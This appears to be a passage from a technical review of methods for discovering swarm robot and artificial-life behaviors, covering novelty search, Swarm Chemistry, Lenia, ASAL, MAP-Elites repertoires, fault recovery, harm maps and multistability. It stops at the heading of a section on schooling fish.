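People get tired, however. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) cites an estimate that a typical session lasts 10 to 20 generations. One remedy is to share the work. On Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures, users can continue from pictures others have published, and together they reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When Woolley and Stanley made that picture the goal of an automated search with the same algorithm, all 20 attempts failed, even with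 30,000 generations each. They attribute the failures to deception, because the pictures that lead to a skull need not look like one.

### Swarm Chemistry

Hiroki Sayama's Swarm Chemistry, from the late 2000s, applies interactive evolution to simulated swarms. Vega and colleagues' Analytical Swarm Chemistry is a different method despite the similar name.

Sayama (2013), in *Guiding Designs of Self-Organizing Swarms*, describes particles that sense the positions and velocities of all others within a certain radius. Each particle steers toward its neighbors' average position (cohesion), turns toward their average velocity (alignment) and moves away from those that are too close (separation). It also steers at random now and then, and adjusts its speed toward a normal value. Eight numbers set the strength of these tendencies, and particles with the same eight numbers belong to the same type.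 A "recipe" lists the types in a swarm and how many particles each has. One of Sayama's examples has 222 particles of four types:

| Parameter and range | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of particles | 97 | 38 | 56 | 31 |
| Sensing radius (0–300) | 226.76 | 57.47 | 15.25 | 113.21 |
| Normal speed (0–20) | 3.11 | 9.99 | 13.58 | 18.25 |
| Maximum speed (0–40) | 9.61 | 35.18 | 3.82 | 38.21 |
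| Cohesion (0–1) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Alignment (0–1) | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Separation (0–100) | 43.35 | 30.96 | 39.51 | 15.78 |
| Chance of random steering (0–0.5) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Self-propulsion (0–1) | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Few engineers would write such a recipe by hand. Type 3, for example, has a maximum speed well below its normal speed. The particles cannot tell the types apart, so any sorting comes only from how they move.

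The user watches several swarms and selects one or two. Selecting one fills the next panel with altered versions of it. Selecting two puts particles from both into one swarm, whereas crossover would combine the parents' parameter values.

A later version lets users mutate, mix, copy or delete any swarm at any time. Twenty-one people spent five minutes with each version and rated the later one significantly higher for control, fun and overall satisfaction, but not for fatigue or the quality of the final design. In a second experiment, teams of three had ten minutes to design an "interesting" swarm, and 21 students then scored every design for how "cool" it was. Designs from the later version scored significantly higher, but the analysis probably overstates the evidence because it treated 588 ratings of only about 28 designs as separate observations.

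The students gave high scores to swarms that held together in clear shapes and low scores to swarms that dispersed. A search that breeds from the swarms people like would therefore tend to eliminate dispersal and leave the chart of behaviors incomplete. Dispersal is one of the behaviors that Brown and colleagues cataloged, and an operator may need to know about it more than about an attractive pattern.

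### Novelty search between human choices

Woolley and Stanley use novelty search for most of the exploring, so the user makes fewer choices. Their program shows a panel of 12 controllers. The user selects some of them and presses one of three buttons. "Step" breeds the next panel directly. "Novelty" runs a novelty search in the background, starting from the selected controllers, until it has found enough new behaviors to fill the panel. "Optimize" runs a fitness-based search, which is useful once a solution is close.

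Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms used the program on Lehman and Stanley's mazes and solved each maze five times. On the hard maze they needed an average of 7,481 simulated runs, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone. They made about 32 choices per solution and pressed "Novelty" for 59% of them. A solution took less than seven minutes on average, about 3.5 times faster than novelty search alone, even counting the time spent waiting for the person.

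The users may have done better only because they could see the route through the maze. To test this, Woolley and Stanley gave a fitness-based search the same advantage by rewarding robots for passing waypoints along the correct route, but it still needed 26,954 runs. They suggest that people also notice subtler signs, such as a robot making needless loops. But people can't see the range of a swarm's possible behaviors as they could see the maze, and Woolley and Stanley accept that only experiments can show whether human insight helps as much on other problems.

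### Two controllers in one swarm

Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, combined novelty search with a human observer to find out what mixed swarms can do. Each swarm had 24 robots with the usual one-bit sensor, but some ran controller A and the rest ran controller B. The search therefore had nine variables:

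[vl0ᴬ, vr0ᴬ, vl1ᴬ, vr1ᴬ, vl0ᴮ, vr0ᴮ, vl1ᴮ, vr1ᴮ, η]

The first eight are wheel speeds, and η is the fraction of robots that run controller A. With 21 values for each speed and five for η, there are about 189 billion combinations.

Across their experiments, Mattson and colleagues found 23 behaviors and counted 18 as new for computation-free robots. In "snake", a line of robots of one type chases one or more robots of the other. In "containment", robots of one type disperse while the others hem them in. In "flail", robots of one type form a cluster that keeps bumping into a line of the other type, which makes the line spin around the cluster.

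The count of 18 new behaviors is generous. In three of them, one type of robot disperses while the other mills, gathers or forms a ring. Another, nested cycles, had already been found by Mattson and Brown in robots with two sensors. Pursuit and encirclement are still surprising, because the robots cannot tell one type from the other.

These results also matter to operators who never planned a mixed swarm, because a software update that reaches only some of the robots would create one. For some pairs of controllers, a small change in the ratio between the two has large and unpredictable effects, while other pairs behave much the same at very different ratios.

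### Novelty search against random sampling

Mattson and colleagues also compared clustering the results of novelty search with clustering random swarms, which the earlier studies had not done. They used one archive from 50 generations of novelty search, with 100 swarms per generation, and another of 5,000 random swarms. They divided each archive into 20 clusters, then watched and labeled one representative per cluster.

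They described the runs in three ways: with the five hand-written features, with the label-trained embedding from Mattson and Brown's study, and with ResNet18, an off-the-shelf network trained to sort images into 1,000 classes. They also tried giving the descriptor separate information about each type of robot, which made no clear difference overall. The table gives the number of distinct behaviors under k-medoids clustering, averaged over three random seeds.

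| Descriptor | Novelty search | Novelty search, types separated | Random sampling | Random sampling, types separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written features | 7.67 | 8.33 | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| Label-trained embedding | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 8.00 |
| ResNet18 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 8.67 | 7.00 |

With only three seeds, a difference of one behavior is weak evidence. Novelty search had a modest advantage with the hand-written features and no consistent advantage with the label-trained embedding. With ResNet18, random sampling found 8.67 behaviors on average and novelty search found 4.67, a gap much larger than the standard errors of 0.33 and 0.66.

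ResNet18 therefore worked well for sorting random runs but poorly for steering a search. Mattson and colleagues suggest that novelty search kept finding runs that had different descriptors but that a person would call random. Their figures support this explanation, since with ResNet18 without separate types, 71.7% of the representatives from novelty search were uninteresting, compared with 26.7% from random sampling. Random sampling doesn't favor controllers that produce quirks in the descriptor, because it doesn't use the descriptor to choose them.

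### Why clustering at the end loses rare behaviors

Clustering 5,000 runs into 20 groups puts an average of 250 runs in each. Suppose ten of the runs show a rare behavior. K-medoids minimizes the total distance between runs and their cluster's representative, and giving those ten runs one of the 20 representatives reduces that total only slightly unless they lie very far from everything else. It will usually put them in a larger neighboring cluster, whose representative shows a different behavior. If novelty search has filled the archive with many kinds of uninteresting runs, those take up even more of the representatives.

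Some behaviors were so rare that they could easily have been missed. Mattson and colleagues labeled 2,160 representatives across all descriptors, clustering methods and seeds. Only one showed "perimeter", in which one type of robot follows the walls around a group of the other type, and two showed cyclic pursuit, the well-known rotating ring.

Their alternative was to show a person the three most novel runs after every generation. A rare behavior has few neighbors when it first appears, so it gets a high novelty score and has a good chance of being shown. The person saves any run that looks interesting and new but, unlike a Swarm Chemistry user, does not affect which swarms breed.

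Mattson and colleagues compared human-in-the-loop novelty search with the best automated result, with a person watching random runs, and with a version of Swarm Chemistry adapted to their robots, in which the user saw eight swarms per generation. They report that the human-in-the-loop search found 91.4% more behaviors than automated search, 38.8% more than random runs and 28.15% more than Swarm Chemistry. The approximate counts below are calculated from those percentages.

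| Method | Runs shown to a person | Behaviors found |
|---|---|---|
| Best automated search | 20 | 8.67 |
| Random runs | 150 | about 12 |
| Swarm Chemistry | 400, including repeats | about 13 |
| Human-in-the-loop novelty search | 150 | 16.66 |

The 91.4% figure is the least informative of the three, because the person saw 150 runs with one method and 20 with the other. Watching 150 random runs also beat the best automated search. The 38.8% gain comes from a fairer comparison, since both methods showed the person 150 runs, although novelty search simulated 5,000 to choose its 150. Nobody tested whether 150 clusters would have done as well as the three most novel runs per generation.

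The observers were the researchers, who knew the simulator and had strong ideas about what counts as a distinct behavior. They ran no user study, so it is unclear whether other people would find as many behaviors or the same ones. The method also depends on the descriptor, so a hazard that barely changes the descriptor would probably never appear on screen.

### Searching Lenia

Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in simulations and other artificial systems, faces the same discovery problem. One of its standard test systems is Lenia, a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid holds a value between 0 and 1, which rises or falls according to the values around it. Most settings produce patterns that die out or fill the grid, but some produce compact shapes, which researchers call animals or solitons, that hold together as they move across the grid.

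Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, searched Lenia by setting goals. After 1,000 random runs, their program repeated four steps:

1. Pick a random point in the descriptor space as the goal.
2. Find the earlier run whose descriptor is closest to it.
3. Mutate that run's settings and simulate the result.
4. Store the settings and the new descriptor.

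The program may never reach the goal, but each attempt starts from the most promising run so far and can end somewhere new. Novelty search has no target and scores runs only after simulating them.

Reinke and colleagues ran each method ten times, with 5,000 simulations per run. Random sampling tried the widest variety of settings but produced less varied patterns than goal-directed search with either hand-written or learned descriptors. The learned descriptors led to more varied animals than the hand-written ones. When the descriptor came from a network with random weights, goal-directed search lost its advantage over random sampling, a failure much like that of novelty search with ResNet18. However, Reinke and colleagues measured variety partly with another network of the kind that produced the learned descriptors, which may have favored those descriptors.

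In *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, Faldor and Cully (2024) applied MAP-Elites and AURORA to a colored version of Lenia with 3,117 variables. The median coverage of MAP-Elites ranged from 38.5% to 52.2%, depending on the descriptor and fitness score. Full coverage was impossible in some cases. When the descriptor was average color, for example, a pure black cell would require a pattern that had died out, and a pure white cell would require one that had filled the grid. Coverage alone does not show which empty cells are impossible to fill.

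AURORA was still adding new patterns after a million simulations. Faldor and Cully take this as evidence of unbounded diversity, but the search might still stop finding new patterns if it ran longer.

Recent work has moved toward richer goals. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) describes a search for patterns that reach a target position despite obstacles. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) extends goal-directed search from single patterns to simulated ecosystems. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) replaces a fixed goal with several scores that depend on the current state of the search.

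### Vision-language models in place of a human observer

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, present a method called Automated Search for Artificial Life, or ASAL. It relies mainly on CLIP, which can compare images with text as well as with each other. ASAL can search in three ways:

- For a target, it looks for a simulation whose image is as similar as possible to a written prompt, such as "a caterpillar".
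- For lasting novelty, it looks for a simulation in which each image differs from all earlier ones.
- For variety, it collects simulations that each differ as much as possible from their nearest neighbor in the collection. This is close to novelty search with k = 1.

The system most like a robot swarm was Boids, in which many simulated birds share one neural network that steers each bird left or right according to its neighbors. The search for variety rediscovered flocking and also found snaking, grouping and circling. Kumar and colleagues also gradually changed the network's weights from those of one Boids simulation to those of another. The simulations in between looked disordered and resembled neither original. A controller halfway between two well-tested ones may therefore not behave like either.

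Judged by eye, CLIP and a second pretrained model both produced more varied collections than a comparison of raw pixels. The poor result with ResNet18 is consistent with this, because Mattson and colleagues compared it with features designed for swarms, which are a much stronger baseline than pixels.

In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) added a second model, Gemma-3, which takes a video of the latest simulation and writes the next prompt. They tested this in Lenia from nine starting prompts, with eight rounds each. When the search targeted only the newest prompt, the novelty score within a simulation rose by an average of 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first and last rounds. When it targeted all the prompts so far, the change was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. Gemma-3 sometimes got stuck; in one search, it repeated the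 word "fragment" in the last four rounds. Some patterns also vanished.

People can also write the prompts themselves. In *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (2025), users' words set the parameters that govern how a simulated swarm moves.

### From artificial life to robots

The search methods used in artificial life carry over to robot swarms more easily than the patterns they find. Goal-directed search needs only a system to run and a way to describe the result. Reinke and colleagues limited themselves to 5,000 simulations so that the method would also suit physical experiments, and other researchers had already used a simple version of it on real oil droplets.

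The patterns depend on physics that robots lack. A Swarm Chemistry particle can sense in every direction and move in any direction at any time, while a two-wheeled robot with a forward sensor can do neither. Lenia's animals have no motors or separate bodies. *Swarm Systems as a Platform for Open-Ended Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sayama, 2024) nevertheless cites work that used recipes to coordinate mixed robot swarms, so the idea of a recipe may be useful even if a particular recipe is not.

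Sayama also compares four classes of simulated swarm, with 500 random runs per class and 24 measurements per run. Letting particles switch types and share information with their neighbors kept the swarms more coherent but also made their group behavior more diverse. If the same is true of robots, adding radio links to hold a swarm together could also produce behaviors its operator has never seen.

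Image-based methods have two weaknesses for robots. First, ASAL compares still images, so a rotating ring and a stationary one can look the same. Kumar and colleagues suggest using models that process video. Second, a simulation may not look like the real system. Bachard and colleagues found it hard to confirm by eye that their simulation was behaving correctly because the simulated filaments did not look quite like real ones. A model that compares simulated robots with camera footage could likewise respond to lighting or background instead of motion.

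Researchers searching for swarm behaviors usually give too little attention to starting positions. Reinke and colleagues found that random values in Lenia's starting grid mostly led to patterns that spread everywhere, so they used small networks to generate structured starting grids. Mattson and colleagues scattered their robots at random. A search could instead vary the starting arrangement along with the controller, and might find patterns such as Steinberg and Solovey's ring with a robot in the middle.

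The filters would also need to change. Faldor and Cully discard any pattern that dies out, explodes or spreads too far, because they are looking for lifelike shapes. An equivalent filter for swarms would discard runs in which the robots stop or scatter, and would have the same drawback for a safety analyst as Mattson and Brown's filter. The person watching a search for hazards should save the runs that would be unacceptable in use, whether or not they are interesting.

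## MAP-Elites and repertoires of swarm controllers

MAP-Elites, one of the two methods that Faldor and Cully used on Lenia, divides behavior space into cells and keeps only the best controller found for each, discarding the rest as it searches. The resulting archive is a repertoire from which an operator, or the swarm itself, can choose a controller for a given task. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the algorithm in 2015, and it is now one of the best-known quality-diversity methods.

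### How MAP-Elites fills its grid

Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, describe a short loop:

1. Divide the range of each number in the descriptor into intervals, which gives a grid of empty cells.
2. Generate a batch of random controllers, simulate them, and compute a descriptor and a fitness score for each.
3. Put each controller in the cell that matches its descriptor. If the cell already holds one, keep whichever has the higher fitness.
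4. Pick a stored controller at random, with equal chances for all, and mutate a copy of it.
5. Simulate the copy and place it by the same rule. Repeat steps 4 and 5, often millions of times.

Suppose MAP-Elites has stored a controller that gathers the robots and has a fitness of 0.6. One mutated copy also gathers them but has a fitness of 0.5, so the algorithm discards it and keeps the parent in that cell. Another copy disperses the robots and has a fitness of 0.2. If the cell for dispersal is empty, the algorithm stores this copy, although an ordinary evolutionary search would probably eliminate it.

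Novelty search selects parents from a population that is separate from its archive. In MAP-Elites the archive is the population, and a better controller replaces the old one in its cell of the grid. MAP-Elites has no novelty score and rewards difference only by keeping any controller that falls in an empty cell. Because the grid has edges, MAP-Elites also does not keep rewarding controllers for moving farther outward, whereas novelty search did when Lehman and Stanley removed the outer walls of their maze.

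An earlier repertoire method tried to improve a novelty archive by replacing its controllers with better ones. Cully and Demiris describe how this eroded the edges of the archive, because a slightly better but more ordinary controller could replace an unusual one nearby. In the MAP-Elites grid, a controller can replace only the one in its own cell. The drawback of MAP-Elites is that it picks parents with equal probability, so a promising controller among 10,000 becomes a parent only once in 10,000 picks on average.

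### Coverage and QD-score

*A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization* (Qin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists coverage and QD-score among the standard measures. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a controller, and QD-score is the sum of the fitness scores of all stored controllers. If a grid has nine cells and five of them hold controllers with fitness scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, coverage is 5/9, or 56%, and the QD-score is 2.6.

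If the search then finds a controller with fitness 0.3 for an empty cell, coverage rises to 67% and the QD-score to 2.9. If it instead replaces the controller that scores 0.2 with one that scores 0.5, the QD-score also rises to 2.9, but coverage stays at 56%. The QD-score alone doesn't show whether a search has found a new behavior or a better version of an old one. Coverage is more relevant for mapping what a swarm can do, although it depends on where the experimenter draws the cell boundaries.

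### When there are too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells, five give 100,000 and ten give 10 billion. Brown and colleagues used five features, so at that resolution their 8,020 archived runs would fill only about 8% of the cells, even if no two runs shared a cell.

A common remedy is to fix the number of cells in advance. The experimenter spreads that many center points evenly through behavior space and assigns each descriptor to the nearest center, which divides the space into Voronoi cells. This keeps the archive small, but the cells span more of each feature's range as features are added. With 4,096 cells in ten dimensions, an average cell has the volume of a cube that spans about 44% of every feature's range. A small mutation rarely moves a controller out of a cell that large, so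 the search has trouble reaching new cells, and controllers with very different behaviors compete for the same one.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, do away with cells. They treat each solution as a light source that is brighter the higher its fitness and whose light fades with distance in behavior space. The value at a behavior b is

v(b) = max fₙ exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

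where fₙ and bₙ are the fitness and descriptor of solution n, the maximum is over all solutions, and σ sets how quickly the light fades. A solution with fitness 0.9 contributes 0.9 at its own behavior, about 0.55 at a distance of σ and 0.12 at 2σ. The soft QD-score is the integral of v over the whole behavior space.

Because that integral is hard to maximize directly, their algorithm maximizes a simpler expression:

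Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

The second sum runs over all pairs of solutions and penalizes those that behave alike. Two solutions with fitness 0.9 and 0.4 have a combined score of 0.7 if they behave identically and almost 1.3 if their behaviors are far apart. A larger γ extends the penalty to more distant pairs, which increases diversity but reduces quality.

On a mathematical test problem with 4 features, this algorithm did slightly worse than two strong methods that use Voronoi cells. With 8 and 16 features it did better than both, although its advantage in QD-score over one of them was not statistically significant. The algorithm needs the derivatives of fitness and descriptor with respect to the solution's parameters, so it is poorly suited to computation-free robots. Their wheel speeds jump when another robot comes into view, so a tiny change in the controller can abruptly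 alter the whole run.

### One swarm, three tasks

A repertoire is useful when a swarm has to balance tasks that conflict. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) simulated drones that had to explore an area, maintain a radio network and locate a transmitter at the same time. Exploring requires the drones to keep moving, while the network covers more ground if they stay still at a fixed spacing.

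Each drone reacts to eight inputs: its six nearest neighbors, the least visited square next to it, and the average of the swarm's estimates of the transmitter's position. For an input at distance d, the controller computes a strength

w(d) = k(2 / (1 + e^(−(d − c)/σ)) − 1) − 2t(d − c)e^(−(d − c)²/σ²)

Here c is a preferred distance, k sets a pull or push that levels off far from c, t sets a force that acts mainly near c, and σ sets how gradually both change. A positive w moves the drone toward the input and a negative one moves it away. For example, with k = 1, t = −0.1, c = 500 m and σ = 100 m, w is 0 at 500 m, about 7.8 at 600 m and about −7.8 at 400 m, which steers the drone toward a distance of 500 m from that neighbor. The drone averages the eight velocities. The least visited square supplies only a direction, so it needs only one number, and the controller has 29 numbers that matter.

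The descriptor consists of three measures, one for each task:

- **Exploration:** the median number of visits to each square of the area.
- **Network:** the area covered by the largest group of connected drones, each with a radio range of 200 m.
- **Location:** the variance of the swarm's estimates of the transmitter's position, where lower is usually better.

Performance on the tasks therefore determines which cell a controller belongs to. The fitness score settles only which controller keeps the cell, and it rewards gentle motion, which saves battery power:

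f = 1 / (‖t‖ + ‖k‖)

The vectors t and k contain the controller's values for all eight inputs. Fitness thus depends only on these values, and crashes or other events in simulation do not affect it.

The grid had 10 × 100 × 10 = 10,000 cells. Engebraaten and colleagues ran eight searches, trying 40,000 controllers in each, and filled an average of 2,031 cells per search (20.3% coverage). Some of the empty cells probably represent combinations that no controller can achieve, such as very frequent visits everywhere with the largest possible network.

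An operator can choose from such a repertoire by cutting the three-dimensional grid into flat slices. Someone who mainly needs radio coverage but also wants to find a transmitter could open the slice with the lowest variance, move along it to the required network area, and take the filled cell with the most exploration. If priorities change, the operator could switch every drone to another stored controller with a short broadcast. Engebraaten and colleagues tested four such switches 1,000 times each. Exploration dropped briefly while the drones rearranged themselves, but afterward the researchers saw no discernible difference from a fresh start. However, they chose the controllers themselves and did not report a test with operators. The map is also less precise than it looks, because many controllers land in a different cell when the simulation runs again.

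Removing inputs from the controller showed how much the repertoire depends on the capability model. Without the distance to the nearest neighbor, only one of eight searches found any controllers with high network coverage. Removing the input for the least visited square or the estimated transmitter position also made the repertoire significantly smaller.

### Building the map from varied environments

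Repertoires can also help robots adapt after a fault. Qin and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which a damaged robot searched a stored map and adapted in less than two minutes, without diagnosing the damage. Adapting a swarm is harder because each robot may have a different fault while all run the same controller.

In *QED*, David Bossens and Danesh Tarapore tested whether a map would contain a suitable controller. They simulated ten wheeled robots on five tasks: gathering, dispersing, flocking, patrolling an area and patrolling its border. Their method, Quality-Environment-Diversity, is a version of MAP-Elites in which each cell stands for a type of environment instead of a type of behavior. Six properties define the environment: the robots' top speed, their number, the size of the arena, the number of obstacles, and the ranges of two kinds of sensor. Each property has four values,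 giving 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. Every new controller runs in a randomly chosen environment and competes only with the best controller so far for that environment.

The comparison methods were three ordinary versions of MAP-Elites, each also with 4,096 cells. The first used three hand-written features of how the robots moved around the arena. The second used ten numbers from Gomes and colleagues' partly automatic procedure. The third, SPIRIT, used 1,024 numbers, which are the probabilities that a robot chooses each of 16 motions in each of 64 sensor states.

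After building the maps, Bossens and Tarapore randomly gave each robot one of seven faults or none, drawing 250 combinations for each task. The faults included front sensors stuck at one value and wheels running at half speed. The table gives median results over all tasks. "Loss" is the drop from the best performance before the fault, and "recovered performance" is given as a share of the best performance any method achieved on the task without faults.

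| Descriptor | Cells filled | Loss with the old controller | Loss with the best controller in the map | Recovered performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment (QED) | 4,094 | 23% | 8% | 88% |
| Hand-written | 1,091 | 25% | 12% | 87% |
| Partly automatic | 130 | 24% | 11% | 87% |
| SPIRIT | 127 | 25% | 12% | 86% |

All four maps recovered at least half of the loss. The advantage of varied environments is smaller than the 8% figure suggests, because QED started lower on some tasks and its recovered performance was only one or two points higher overall. In dispersal, its best controller before any fault reached 84% of the maximum, compared with 95–98% for the others, and it was still behind after recovery. It did better on both patrolling tasks. In one border-patrolling example, all four methods made robots with faulty front sensors drive backward and use their rear sensors. With the other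 methods, robots with a bad wheel circled on the spot and caused traffic jams, while QED's robots kept clear of them.

Flocking failed with every map, and even the best stored controllers reached only 17–24% of the maximum after the faults. A robot with a weak left wheel and one with a weak right wheel need different corrections to drive in the same direction, and the same controller cannot provide both.

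Comparing coverage between descriptors is misleading. QED filled almost every cell because it chooses the environment before each test, so it can put a controller in any cell. When the researchers sorted all the controllers by the SPIRIT descriptor instead, QED's controllers filled only 49 cells on average, compared with 55 for those from the hand-written descriptor and 51 for those from SPIRIT.

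### Searching the map in 30 trials

The recovery figures in *QED* assume that the swarm can try every controller in the map without penalty. In *Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation*, Bossens and Tarapore (2020) replaced this exhaustive search with at most 30 trials. They simulated six robots that collect food and bring it to a nest, and used MAP-Elites to build maps of about 500 controllers. The best of these controllers collected just over five items per robot.

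After a fault, the swarm starts from the performance that the map recorded for each controller. It then chooses the controller with the highest value of

predicted performance + α × uncertainty

where α sets how much the search favors controllers whose performance is uncertain. All the robots run the chosen controller, measure how much food they collect, and adjust the predictions for similar behaviors. For example, if the map predicted 5 items but the robots collected 2, the shortfall is 3. The prediction for a behavior with a similarity of 0.8 then drops by about 2.4, while predictions for very different behaviors hardly change. One bad trial can therefore rule out a whole region of the map.

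The table compares this method with random search, gradient ascent (which moves toward better-performing behaviors), and a version of the method that starts from the same prediction for every controller. The numbers are average performance, in food items per robot, after all the trials.

| Disturbance | Map-based predictions | Uniform predictions | Random search | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
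| Obstacle sensor faults | 3.01 | 1.95 | 2.48 | 2.32 |
| Ground sensor faults | 1.93 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Wheel faults | 1.62 | 1.09 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| One robot blocking the nest | 2.79 | 2.30 | 2.39 | 2.16 |
| One robot stuck on a food source | 2.85 | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Only one food source left | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Map-based predictions gave the highest average in all 18 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. But random search trailed by only about 10% to 20%, so a varied repertoire accounts for much of the recovery. The predictions also help less when conditions no longer resemble those in which the map was made. With only one food source left, the version with uniform predictions improved just as quickly.

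In a decentralized version, each robot tries a different controller and shares its results with robots that have the same fault. This version found better controllers than even an exhaustive search for one that all robots could share. However, performance fell when each robot in the swarm ran its own best controller, because a controller that works well for one robot may interfere with the others. The robots must also know which of them have the same fault.

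### Teams trained by reinforcement learning

Mutation is inefficient when a controller is a large neural network, because most random changes to thousands of weights achieve nothing useful. *Quality-Diversity for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the MAP-Elites archive but improves the controllers with reinforcement learning, which adjusts their weights to increase reward. Its method, MIQD, uses a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward an action will bring. MIQD also adds a bonus for actions that fit a randomly chosen target behavior, so training can push a team toward a particular part of the map.

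MIQD computes the descriptor for this bonus over short windows of about 50 steps instead of a whole run. When it combines two teams, it swaps whole agents instead of mixing their network weights.

Chen and colleagues tested MIQD on four simulated walking and running bodies, using the share of time each foot touched the ground as the descriptor. MIQD's coverage, QD-scores and maximum fitness were consistently strong compared with those of four existing methods adapted to teams, and on the running "half-cheetah" it beat all four on every measure. On a two-legged walker, one of the existing methods matched another's coverage but had a lower QD-score, which Chen and colleagues attribute to that method's focus on diversity at the expense of performance.

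Each of these teams consists of two agents that control different joints of the same body, so unlike robots in a swarm, they can't drift apart, block each other's view or form clusters. The results suggest a way to build repertoires for robots with large neural networks, but the method has not yet been tested on the problems that make swarms hard to predict.

### What the best controller in a cell can hide

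MAP-Elites compares the controllers in a cell by fitness alone, so a hazard that affects neither the fitness nor the descriptor doesn't affect which controller is kept. In Engebraaten and colleagues' simulation, for example, neither measure includes the distance between drones. Two controllers may explore equally well, maintain equally large networks and locate the transmitter equally precisely, while one of them sends drones across each other's paths at close range. MAP-Elites keeps the one with smaller weights, even if it is the dangerous one. If the dangerous one is discarded, the finished map contains no sign that such a controller exists.

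The second outcome is fine for an operator who will only run controllers from the repertoire, but it is a problem for an analyst who needs to know what else the swarm could do. About 95% of the controllers that Engebraaten and colleagues tried in each search do not appear in the final repertoire. A complete log would include them, but it would still come from a search that bred only from the best controller in each cell.

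A weak descriptor can also put success and failure in the same cell. In earlier experiments, Engebraaten and colleagues measured exploration by the average number of visits, and evolution produced drones that only alternated between two squares. Switching to the median fixed that, but the location measure can still put a swarm whose estimates agree closely on the wrong place in the same cell as one that has found the transmitter.

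### Mapping harm instead of quality

An analyst could replace fitness with a harm score, such as the number of collisions or the time robots spend outside a permitted area, and keep the most harmful controller in each cell. Suppose the search tries four controllers that all belong in the same cell:

| Controller | Performance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 5 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 |
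| D | 0.1 | 11 |

An ordinary map keeps A, which makes this behavior look safe. A harm map keeps D and shows that the same behavior can involve 11 collisions. The analyst has to run a new search to build the harm map, because the old archive has discarded D. The new search also breeds from harmful controllers, so it explores parts of the controller space that the ordinary search would soon abandon. Each cell keeps its own worst case, so the harm map contains a range of different failures instead of many versions of the same crash.

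Neither map includes B, which may be the most important of the four because it performs nearly as well as A and a designer might well deploy it. Qin and colleagues describe a version of MAP-Elites that stores several controllers per cell, keeping each one that no other beats on every score. With performance and harm as the two scores, it would keep A, B and D and drop only C, which B beats on both. A designer could instead add harm to the descriptor as an extra feature. Five levels of harm would increase Engebraaten and colleagues' 10,000 cells to 50,000, but an operator could then see which behaviors are available at each level and exclude the dangerous ones.

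None of these swarm studies built a harm map. The closest work that Qin and colleagues describe searches for varied test scenarios in which a fixed, trained controller earns little reward. A harm map can reveal only the kinds of harm that its score measures, and a low score in a cell means only that the search found nothing worse there.

Harm scores would be especially useful for recovery after a fault, because Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimization tests candidate controllers on the working swarm. It selects them by their predicted food collection, so a controller that collects plenty of food while ramming other robots could be among the first tested. An operator could remove harmful controllers from the map beforehand, but would have to test for harm with faulty robots too, since a controller that is harmless in a healthy swarm may cause collisions once some robots can no longer steer straight.

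## One controller, several behaviors

A repertoire lists each controller under a single behavior, although one controller can produce several. Suppose a swarm forms a rotating ring in one trial and scatters in the next, with no change to its program. A parameter may have changed because a robot failed or the sensors' range shrank. The robots may have started in a different arrangement, with the same parameters. Or the ring may have formed again and then broken up because of a chance series of sensor errors and wheel slips.

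A controller is multistable if it can produce several lasting group behaviors under the same conditions, with the robots' starting positions or noise determining which one occurs. Other causes of different behaviors under one controller don't involve multistability. An operator can count the robots and measure the sensor range before launch, but those checks don't reveal whether the controller is multistable.

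### Basins of attraction and hysteresis

The basin of attraction of a behavior is the set of starting arrangements that lead to it. A common picture is a ball on a landscape with two valleys. Each valley floor is a lasting behavior, the slopes around it are its basin, and a ridge separates the two valleys. Without noise, the ball's starting point determines where it ends up. Noise shakes the ball, and a strong enough shake carries it over the ridge.

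Kramers' formula gives the rate of such escapes when the noise is weak. The rate is proportional to

exp(−2ΔU/σ²)

where ΔU is the height of the ridge above the valley floor and σ is the strength of the noise. Suppose 2ΔU/σ² is 8. Doubling the noise reduces it to 2, which makes escapes about 400 times as frequent. A swarm that switched behavior once a week in a quiet laboratory would then switch about every 25 minutes.

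Changing a parameter reshapes the landscape. If the valley holding the ball becomes shallower and disappears, the ball rolls into the other. Restoring the parameter brings the first valley back, but the ball stays in the second until that valley disappears too. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. An unwanted behavior may therefore continue after an operator undoes the change that caused it.

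### Schooling fish

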